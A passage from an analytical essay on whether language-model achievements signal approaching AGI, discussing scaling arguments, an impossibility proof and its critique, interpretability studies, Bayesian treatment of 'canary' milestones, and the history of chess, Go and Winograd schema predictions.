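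The explanation is attractive, but Gwern proposed it after seeing what GPT-3 could do. Gwern admitted knowing of no one who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear at that size, and wrote that nobody could say what the next drop in loss would bring.

### The step that does not follow

Put together, the argument for the canary claim runs as follows:

1. Every kind of knowledge can improve word prediction.
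2. Larger models with more data and computation predict better.
3. So larger models will acquire more and more kinds of knowledge, including the ability to reason.
4. So, with enough scale, they will reach general intelligence.

The first step is hard to dispute, and the scaling laws support the second within the range developers have tested. The third and fourth steps don't follow from the mathematics.

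Gwern asks us to imagine a model that predicts every text as well as a person could, including dialogues, analogies and mathematics lessons. Gwern argues that it would be odd to deny that such a model understood anything, and that it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text. Even if this is right, we can't infer from it what a real model learns before reaching that level.

The loss is an average, so models with the same loss can contain different knowledge. The first model in the freezer example gave "will" a probability of 1/2 and "freeze" a probability of 1/8. A second model that gave each word a probability of 1/4 would have the same loss, 2 bits per word, but would contain more knowledge about freezers and less about common verbs. In a real model, the same small improvement in average loss might come from better reasoning or from thousands of extra memorised facts.

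Gwern saw this problem too, writing that the argument from perfect prediction "never struck me as convincing" on its own and comparing it to algorithms that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason might take more text than exists. The networks might need to be impossibly large, or might have the wrong design for abstraction. Or they might keep getting better at imitating the surface of text and absorbing facts without ever learning to reason much. GPT-3's performance changed Gwern's mind. That is a reasonable thing to be persuaded by, but it makes the scaling hypothesis a bet that a trend will continue, with much less support from information theory than it first appears to have.

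Better prediction may also fail to produce some parts of general intelligence. Developers normally freeze a model's internal numbers after training, so even a perfect predictor of text would store nothing from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory storage in their definition of general intelligence. To meet a definition like theirs, developers would have to add some way of learning after training, however low the model's loss.

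In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a news article about a 2026 paper, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest gives tide tables as an example of prediction without understanding, since people compiled them long before they knew what caused tides. She is criticising psychologists who treat a model's predictions of human behaviour as an explanation of it, but the example also bears on step 3. The comparison is imperfect because a tide table covers only particular places, while a language model has to predict texts it has never seen. Training therefore pushes the model harder towards general patterns, though this doesn't guarantee that the patterns are the real causes.

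### Form and meaning

A different objection is that text is the wrong material to learn from, however well a model predicts it. Manning explains that the dominant approach in linguistics and the philosophy of language defines a word's meaning as the set of things in the world that it describes. A model trained on text learns only from the contexts in which words appear. Manning cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* for the view that facts about contexts aren't a theory of meaning at all.

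He disagrees, arguing that meaning comes from a word's network of connections to objects and other words. The more of these connections someone has, the better they understand the word. In his example of the shehnai, an Indian oboe, he imagines a person who knows it only from two sentences in a novel. Shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house for a week, and a man dislikes the instrument's wail but is determined to meet the expectations of the groom's family. The reader can work out that a shehnai is a kind of pipe and has something to do with weddings. Someone who has held a shehnai but knows nothing else about it wouldn't know about its link to weddings. Knowledge from text can therefore include things that experience leaves out, so it isn't simply a weaker version of knowledge from experience.

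I think this is right about people, but it is less clear that it applies to models. The person reading the novel has already heard pipes and has probably been to a wedding, and can connect the new word to those memories. A model trained only on text has no such memories and can connect words only to other words. The shehnai example therefore shows that text can add to the understanding of someone who already has experience of the world, but not that text could supply all of that understanding.

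Bender and Koller would presumably reject Manning's definition. The forerunner claim depends more on whether the missing connections cause failures that more text can't fix, and neither side's definition settles that.

In 2022, Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning predicted that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their prediction is easier to test, because it is about what such a system can do. Manning's view was closer to theirs than the canary label suggests, because he thought the most promising direction was to train on images and other data as well as text. His example was DALL·E, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text to draw what a sentence describes.

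### An attempted proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by machine learning, even with perfect data. They argue that any system that appears to have it in the next few decades would be a "decoy". This is a much stronger claim than most objections to the scaling hypothesis, which leave room for a better method or richer data.

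They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every possible learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can also draw as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves roughly as people do. The standard is very low. For a situation s, the program A must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

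B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation, and the bars mean the number of behaviours in each set. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, choosing at random would succeed 10% of the time. The program has to beat this rate by a margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the situation's complexity, n, grows, but not too fast. Dr Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

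Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is nevertheless intractable. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a solution exists in principle, but the resources needed to find it would become astronomical as situations grow more complex.

The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already knew to be intractable. In that problem, you receive examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and are promised that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a practical method that always worked, you could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running that method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat a coin toss. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no practical solution, Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

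Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can imitate reasonably quickly, including a code designed to be unbreakable. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the code. For their proof to work, van Rooij and colleagues have to assume a method that works on every such source, which building AGI does not require. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are infeasible to learn from examples.

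Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof. It uses no facts about human behaviour, so you could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, and the same proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

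Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Someone playing chess follows the rules of chess, which excludes most of the sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. A network can also be designed to suit particular patterns in the data, as one family of networks suits photographs. A valid proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that no feasible method could exploit its structure. Guerzhoy considers a possible repair based on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, some of which are infeasible to learn from their results. But people usually need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and including the intermediate steps in the data might make those algorithms learnable.

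I find Guerzhoy's criticism convincing. He says he hasn't proved the opposite, so there is still no proof either that learning from data can produce AGI or that it can't. Van Rooij has not changed her mind, and repeats in Radboud University's article that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition, or even close.

### Images, tools and rewards

These arguments mostly concern models that learn by predicting text, but the systems of 2026 also learn from images and rewards and can use tools. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts that a language model works by predicting the next token, but calls it a mistake to treat that as a full description of a system built around the model. His examples include GeneGPT, which connected an existing language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while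 language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The model still predicted tokens, but some of them triggered database searches, and the results were added to the text it used for its next predictions.

Training by reward changes more than this, because it alters the network itself. The network no longer has to match what people wrote if something else scores better. Lin describes a related method, FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and separate software scores them. It found mathematical constructions that were new to people, so it wasn't limited to what existing text contained. He adds that such methods work best where software can check the answers, and less well where people disagree about what a good answer is.

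LeCun and Browning's prediction is about language alone, so it doesn't cover the leading systems, which are trained on more than language. Bender and Koller's objection is weaker against a model that was trained on pictures of a shehnai, or that runs a program and gets the result back, although someone who thinks meaning requires a body and a life could still raise it. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument covers images as well as text, and Guerzhoy's reply is equally strong for both.

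Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the work for which models get the credit. People choose the data, the network's design, the training task and the measure of success, and then often write a careful prompt. The model only adjusts its parameters to fit. He points out that in the real world, much of the difficulty is deciding what the problem is. Training by reward doesn't remove this dependence on people, because someone still has to decide what to reward.

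Roitblat's description of what the model contributes is too dismissive, though. Simple adjustments, repeated often enough, can produce something complicated, as natural selection did. He also predicts that models can repeat insights from the web but can't produce new ones. His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares that 31 dominoes can't cover. You could try arrangements for a very long time without proving this, but it follows once you notice that each domino covers one dark and one light square and the missing corners were the same colour. A model can explain this because people have written about it many times. If the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, and a model supplied an essential new idea, Roitblat's prediction was wrong.

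It can be hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the people using it. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher. Lin uses this to show that it matters how people and models work together, and reports that a later trial with a better procedure raised doctors' accuracy from 75% to between 82% and 85%. Roitblat points out that the researchers in the original trial had spent considerable time on the prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own in a few minutes. He credits the prompt writers with the difference. That seems too strong to me, because a prompt can't make a model diagnose diseases it knows nothing about, but the difference in prompting does make the 16 points harder to interpret.

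The argument for the canary claim has a similar problem. If a system succeeds because of rewards and tools, its success is weaker evidence that predicting text builds general knowledge, but it could still support the modest version of the forerunner claim.

### Looking inside a model

Like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Roitblat warns that a correct answer doesn't show what process produced it. But researchers can examine the network's internal vectors while it works, and they can alter them to see how the output changes. Altering the vectors is more informative than examining them, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

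Anthropic has published several studies of model internals. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, the company's earlier *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced hidden reasoning steps, planning in poetry, and circuits that worked across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A more ambitious study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), looked for concepts that a model represents internally but doesn't write down.

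Their method relies on a simple idea. If a vector in the middle of the network represents a concept that the model could talk about, then strengthening it slightly should make the model more likely to say the corresponding word, either now or later. They measured this effect for each layer ℓ with a table of numbers:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a derivative, which measures how much the final vector changes when the earlier one changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand varied prompts so that the result would reflect which words a vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's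 usual last step gives a ranked list of words. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

When asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five. But as the model progressed, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which the model wrote. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in a program or identified what a protein does from its raw sequence. These words were neither copies of the input nor the next words of the output, so they would have been of little use to a model that only tracked which words tend to follow which.

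A list of suggestive words could be a by-product of the real computation, so experiments that change the vectors are stronger evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the activity that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations mostly undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the model reasons with at least some of the concepts the lens reveals.

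They compare this to a neuroscience theory that many specialised brain processes share information through a limited "global workspace". They don't claim the model has everything the theory describes. In the brain, information circulates back and forth, while in a transformer it passes through the layers in one direction for each word. They also take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

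Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can use the same representation in different operations, depending on the task, and that these representations interact with more of the network than others do. This flexibility is relevant to the canary claim because you would expect something like it if a model had general methods and not just a separate trick for each kind of question. It is also an example against Vannacci's argument, since knowing that a model optimises word prediction didn't tell anyone that it would keep track of being halfway through a count.

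These findings call for caution, partly because the lens only finds concepts that match a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues have tried extensions for longer phrases. Its results are also mostly unreadable in about the first third of the network. Because the lens is an approximation based on small changes, it may miss concepts that the model uses in more complicated ways. Anthropic's researchers were also studying their own company's models. The company invited outside commentary, and its main reviewers were well qualified because they had helped develop the workspace theory for the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but it would be better if an independent team repeated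 the experiments. Outsiders can at least try the lens on some open models.

It is also hard to tell how much of this structure comes from predicting text, because Sonnet 4.5 had a lot of further training after pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues compared one model that had further training with its pretrained-only version. They found that the later training gave the workspace the assistant's "point of view", such as concern for safety while the model was still reading a request. This suggests that pretraining had already built some kind of workspace and that later training changed what went into it.

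A concept that a model uses in its reasoning can still be wrong. The lens can show that the concept "freeze" is active in a model when it processes text about ice cream, and an experiment can show that this concept affects the model's answer. To find out whether the model has a sound general idea of how freezing works, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example with salt water or an unplugged freezer, and check whether its answers stay consistent.

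## When an achievement counts as an early sign: the inference and its record

Neither the theory of word prediction nor the study of model internals settles whether language models lead to AGI, so people mostly argue from achievements. When a system passes an exam or wins a game, they conclude that AGI is closer than they thought. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows when that conclusion is justified.

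### How much one success should change your mind

Let H be the hypothesis that AGI is near, under a fixed definition and deadline, such as "within ten years". Let E be the achievement. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that AGI is near once you know about the achievement. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before you knew about it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the achievement if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is not near.

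Suppose, using made-up numbers, that you think there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a model passes a hard medical exam. You would have given this an 80% chance if AGI was near and a 10% chance if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 raises them to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

Now suppose you learn that a program could pass by matching the questions to a huge store of old exam papers. You decide that a pass was 60% likely even if AGI was far away. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.33, the odds become 1 to 3, and your estimate that AGI is near rises only from 20% to 25%.

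You can do the same calculation for a failure. In each row of this table, the prior probability that AGI is near is 20%, and the chance of success if it is near is 80%.

| Chance of success if AGI is not near | Probability that AGI is near, after a success | Probability that AGI is near, after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

With the 60% test, a failure lowers the probability by nine points, while a success raises it by only five. So a sceptic can, without contradiction, give little weight to a system's success on a test and still count a failure against it. This makes sense for abilities that AGI would need but that much less capable systems could also have. But someone who thinks a success would be no evidence at all has to treat a failure the same way.

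Weak evidence can also add up. Five independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a probability of 20% to about 51%. But a language model's successes are rarely independent, because the same training may have produced all of them.

Most arguments about canaries are about P(E | not H), the chance that the achievement would have happened even if H were false. Nobody can measure this chance directly, so people estimate it from how a system works, what else an ability would make possible, and what followed earlier achievements.

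### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed his canaries in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He was tired of speculation about superintelligence and wanted warning signs people could observe. By "canary" he meant a fundamental new capability that would warn of further breakthroughs. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a critical blog post, reprints the whole article.

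He did not count the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. He thought a machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence, so the warning would come too late. He had a demanding test in mind, and said in the Stanford HAI interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he would start by giving the program the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays. His interviewer, John Etchemendy, objected that the programs that did well on Turing tests were designed to fool the judge, for example by changing the subject, and that such tricks might work in any conversation of limited length. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, but this did not lead to agreement that AGI had arrived, which suggests that Etchemendy was right, at least about short conversations.

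Etzioni also excluded games because he thought people did most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He called AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol "a human victory".

He named four canaries:

1. **Programs that formulate their own learning problems.** Etzioni compared machine learning to baby penguins "fishing" when their parents catch the fish, chew it and feed it to them. This canary would fall when a program could decide what to learn, label the data and define the measure of error that training should reduce.
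2. **Self-driving cars.** Only human-level driving would count. Cars that were safe enough for limited use would not.
3. **AI doctors.** A system would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, with roughly the abilities of a human doctor across a wide range of situations.
4. **Limited versions of the Turing test.** Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. A substantive conversation on a rich topic would count.

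The conversation canary has clearly fallen, since today's language models can discuss almost any topic at length and handle questions like the one about the trophy. Etzioni's example was already out of date when he published it. In November 2019, researchers had a system that scored 90% on sentences of this type, so Alexa's failure didn't show what the best systems could do.

The canary about learning problems is harder to judge. Agents in late 2026 can write and run programs, so they can do much of the labelling and coding once someone gives them a goal. But Roitblat's point that people make choices such as which goal to pursue still applies to agents that follow instructions.

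AI doctors have also made partial progress. In the 2024 trial discussed earlier, GPT-4 alone did better than doctors at diagnosis, but diagnosis is only part of the job Etzioni described. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial doesn't show how much of the rest a current system could do.

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a canary milestone that has not been reached. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but Etzioni said such limited use would not count. In November 2026, LeCun complained that no car could drive itself under all conditions, which was the standard Etzioni had set.

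So a machine can converse well years before it can drive everywhere. Etzioni did not claim his canaries would fall together, but he did say there would be "ample time" to prepare for human-level AI once one fell. The *Response* objects that a canary is only informative if human-level AI is close behind it, in which case there may not be much time. This is a problem for some of his canaries, such as a complete AI doctor. It would be strong evidence because it is hard to imagine one without general intelligence, but for the same reason it would give little warning.

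### Mapping which advances enable others

The blog post also criticizes Etzioni for picking his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose them in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), a year after his article. They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when AI will reach a given level, because the answers don't reveal why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

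Their method has three steps. The first is to ask experts from several fields about the limits of current AI and turn each limit into a milestone. They recommend asking machine-learning researchers what goes wrong with the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers for milestones on the way to human-level AI, because that is outside those researchers' expertise.

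Next, the experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow further progress on B. Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with interviews that Cremer had done with 25 experts. The target was high-level machine intelligence, which they define as matching an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They found three candidates:

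- **Variable binding and disentangled representations:** the ability to represent the parts of something separately and recombine them, as you do when you let x stand for any number. They expected this to help a system form concepts, do mathematics, use grammar and remember flexibly.
- **Flexible memory:** being able to keep what has been learned and draw on it again later. They expected this to make continual learning possible.
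- **Positing unobservables:** the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or someone's intentions.

They drew the arrows themselves instead of convening a group of experts, and they call the map far from definitive. Still, its predictions can be checked against later systems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025. Either language models have acquired something like variable binding, or they can do mathematics without it and the arrow from variable binding to mathematics was wrong. Studies of model internals make the first explanation plausible but don't establish it. Flexible memory looks like the better canary, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information and still lacked the continual learning that was supposed to depend on it.

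The method gives people a reason to think that P(E | not H) is low for a particular milestone, which is more than Etzioni offered. But that reason depends on the map being accurate, and experts could share the same mistaken picture of how the parts of intelligence are related. Cremer and Whittlestone also recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they would rather monitor a few irrelevant milestones than miss an important one. That is sensible for governments deciding what to monitor, but it means that some canaries will be weak evidence. They also acknowledge that progress after a canary milestone is reached could be too fast to leave time for a response.

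### The first-step fallacy

An achievement may be a real advance, but towards something other than general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) calls overlooking this the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had earlier used the term for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in human-level intelligence, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

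Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the idea of the first-step fallacy to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was writing about the AI optimism of the 1960s. An earlier example came in the 1950s, when the Logic Theorist program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that people took this to mean human-level intelligence was close. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reports that in 1965 Dreyfus identified a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in the field.

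In Bayesian terms, the monkey's climb has a likelihood ratio of 1, because monkeys would climb trees whether or not anyone was about to reach the moon. It is a fallacy to assume that an achievement has a higher ratio just because it is impressive, but it is equally wrong to assume that the ratio is always 1. We know that climbing can't take a monkey to the moon because we know how climbing works and how far away the moon is. We don't know how language models work or how far away human-level general intelligence is.

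Mitchell explains why people overrate some achievements. Adults find chess and advanced mathematics difficult, so they assume that a machine that can do them must be able to do easier things too. But perception, movement and ordinary conversation seem easy only because people do them without noticing how. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. LeCun made the same point in 2026 in his remark about eight-year-olds and robots. However, machines can now hold a conversation, so Moravec's observation is a poor guide to which ability they will gain next.

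### Chess, Go and Winograd schemas

Chess was an early test of the idea. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". No computer had become champion by 1988, when Raj Reddy included a world-champion chess machine in his grand challenges for the field, according to AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

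As Mitchell recounts, people hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. It did not lead to a more general system. Deep Blue relied on searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which works well for a game with fixed rules but helps little with most of what people do. A machine could master chess without general intelligence, so P(E | not H) was much higher than the early optimists had supposed.

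Go was expected to be harder to master this way because it has far more possible moves. When AlphaGo won in 2016, DeepMind's researchers called the game one of "the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus replied that charades, which needs acting, language and an understanding of other minds, was much harder for AI. It is less clear that experts had regarded Go as a sign of AGI. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay about AGI warnings, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), disagreed about this. One had put Go on a list of things that would happen shortly before the end, while another had only heard that Go would take at least ten more years.

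AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, but Etzioni noted in 2020 that its scope had not broadened much since 2017. The program was therefore a poor early sign of general AI. Training by reward, which was central to AlphaGo, was a better one, because developers now use it to produce reasoning models that solve problems in many fields. Someone who said in 2016 that this method would matter for more general AI had a point, even if the victory over Lee Sedol was weak evidence for it.

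Winograd schemas are the most useful case because their inventor designed them to measure understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts their history. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. One famous example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other sentence in the pair replaces "feared" with "advocated".

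In the first sentence "they" means the councilmen, and in the second it means the demonstrators. People can tell without effort because they know why a council might refuse a permit. Hector Levesque, who proposed the challenge, required that simple tricks not work. A pair was invalid if grammar and basic word meanings were enough to find the answer, or if one candidate occurred more often near the key word. The system saw one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time.

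Levesque thought this would be a better test than Turing's. The test's developers believed that a system that could reason with the knowledge in the schemas would know much more and could acquire new knowledge. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2019, pretrained language models with some further training on similar problems raised accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November.

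Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas was no substitute for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". The language models of 2019 support that conclusion. BERT, from the same generation, lost nearly all its apparent skill at judging arguments when researchers removed a verbal cue. But unlike AlphaZero, language models later acquired many other abilities. The developers expected success to come with wider knowledge, which was wrong about the systems of 2019 but looks much better as a forecast of how those systems would develop.

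The record contains one clear failure and two disputed cases. The failure is chess, since nobody serious claims that AGI arrived within ten years of the 1997 victory. AlphaGo's victory and the Winograd result were ten and seven years old when Brockman and Huang said that AGI was here. If they are right, both results came shortly before AGI. If AGI is still decades away, all three were false alarms. The record therefore can't settle whether AGI has arrived, because how we judge two of its three cases depends on the answer.

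All three were also single tasks. An engineer can often find a special method for one task, but finding a separate one for each of hundreds is much harder. So the record shows that success on a narrow test is weak evidence, but we can't infer much from it about a single system that passes many different tests.

### Did the sceptics move the bar?

People who think AGI is near often complain that whenever a machine passes a test, sceptics decide that the test never mattered. In *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it*, the blogger Philosophy Bear repeats an old joke that intelligence is whatever computers can't do yet, and argues that these changing standards have hidden real progress. Google's PaLM scored about 96% on a Winograd schema test, which should have satisfied anyone who had treated the test as a measure of common sense. Philosophy Bear thought that a text-based system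 combining the strengths of PaLM and GPT-3 would need only the ability to keep learning after training to be an AGI.

Philosophy Bear also points out that some standards for AGI are higher than most people could meet. Metaculus, a forecasting site, defined even a "weakly general" system as one that could pass a type of Turing test, score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, do well in SAT mathematics and explore every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Philosophy Bear thinks most people would fail at least part of this.

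Several readers replied that there had never been a clear bar to move. One suggested that people had assumed that anything able to talk sensibly about everything must also understand it. In this reader's account, they gave up the assumption because of what they learned from meeting a system that could talk about everything but was worse than people at working out what someone wanted.

That reply is right in principle. After a success, you may know how the system passed, and this can legitimately raise your estimate of P(E | not H), as in the medical exam example. But such a revision is hard to distinguish from making excuses.

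Winograd schemas pass a fairly strict check, because the doubts came before the success. In February 2011, eight years before systems solved the schemas, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had written most of them, and predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". That April, Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan, whose system was the first to do much better than chance, was a graduate student.

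Levesque's conditions were also hard to apply, which is a defect in the test whether or not any machine has passed it. He had ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together, but Kocijan and colleagues point out that he didn't specify which texts to count them in. A program trained on a large part of the internet has access to far more of these patterns than the test's developers had in mind.

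Marcus, a co-author of the paper, had a reputation as a critic of neural networks to protect. But Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped develop the challenge and can't have enjoyed writing that its critics had been right all along, so their verdict deserves more weight.

Test names make the problem worse. Mitchell borrows "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. She thinks names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation" have the same effect. When a machine beats the human score, journalists report that it understands language better than people do. A sceptic who points out that the test measured something narrower is correcting a misleading name, not raising the standard for understanding.

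If success on the schemas was worthless as evidence, so were the failures of 2016, and nobody should have cited them to show that machines lacked common sense. Etzioni's use of Alexa is easier to defend. He argued that a system that couldn't understand "it" was unlikely to take over the world, which is true even if many harmless systems can understand "it". A sceptic who doesn't say in advance what success would count as evidence is making a claim that no result could refute.

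### Why there may never be an agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that people waiting for a clear sign of AGI would not get one. His essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students seated with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time.

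Yudkowsky concludes that people look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, and that nobody wants to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment. He argues that there is no equivalent event for AGI that everyone has agreed in advance to treat as the signal.

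So far he has been right about the lack of agreement. In 2021 AI100 listed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an open grand challenge. AI systems have since achieved gold-medal results, and Chen and colleagues cited them in *Nature* as evidence that AGI had arrived, but this did not persuade their critics. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer, uses an olympiad gold as its example of an event that could have served as an alarm if enough people had agreed on it beforehand. It adds that machines achieved other proposed signs, namely chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, without convincing most people that AGI was imminent, although driving would not count as achieved by Etzioni's standard.

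Yudkowsky's explanation is less secure than his prediction. Fear of embarrassment may have kept some researchers quiet, but chess was also weak evidence, which was a good reason not to treat it as an alarm. And by September 2026 the president of OpenAI was saying in public that AGI was here, so the idea was hardly too embarrassing to express. People disagreed because they used different definitions and interpreted the same results differently. There can also be evidence without an alarm, as in Yudkowsky's own example, where the smoke was there before any alarm went off.

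### Failed predictions on both sides

Yudkowsky also argued that important technologies often seem decades away, even to many scientists, five years before they appear. A reader on the website MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

The reader had plenty of examples to choose from. Mitchell collects many of them:

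- In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious.
- In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.
- In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.
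- In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

Sceptics have also made bad predictions, mostly when they named a particular task. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocks Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was an opponent and may not have put the argument fairly, but robots now play table tennis. Computers beat top Go players well before many people expected, and accuracy on Winograd schemas rose from near chance to 90% in about three years.

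One prediction on Mitchell's list was much closer than Simon's or Shannon's. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote that human-level AI would be passed in the mid-2020s. When Mitchell quoted this in 2021, it looked like another example of overconfidence. By Chen and colleagues' 2026 account, Legg was about right, while Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-5 suggest that he was too early.

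These examples aren't a fair sample, because Mitchell was looking for overconfident forecasts, Papert was looking for a way to embarrass Dreyfus, and dull predictions that came true are easily forgotten. Still, the optimists were mostly wrong about general ability, which they often expected soon after success at one task, while the sceptics were mostly wrong about how long a particular task would remain out of reach. A forecaster who had learned from both would expect machines to pass the next hard test sooner than the sceptics think, but would raise the probability of AGI only modestly when they passed it.

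## Demonstrations of general ability and lists of failures

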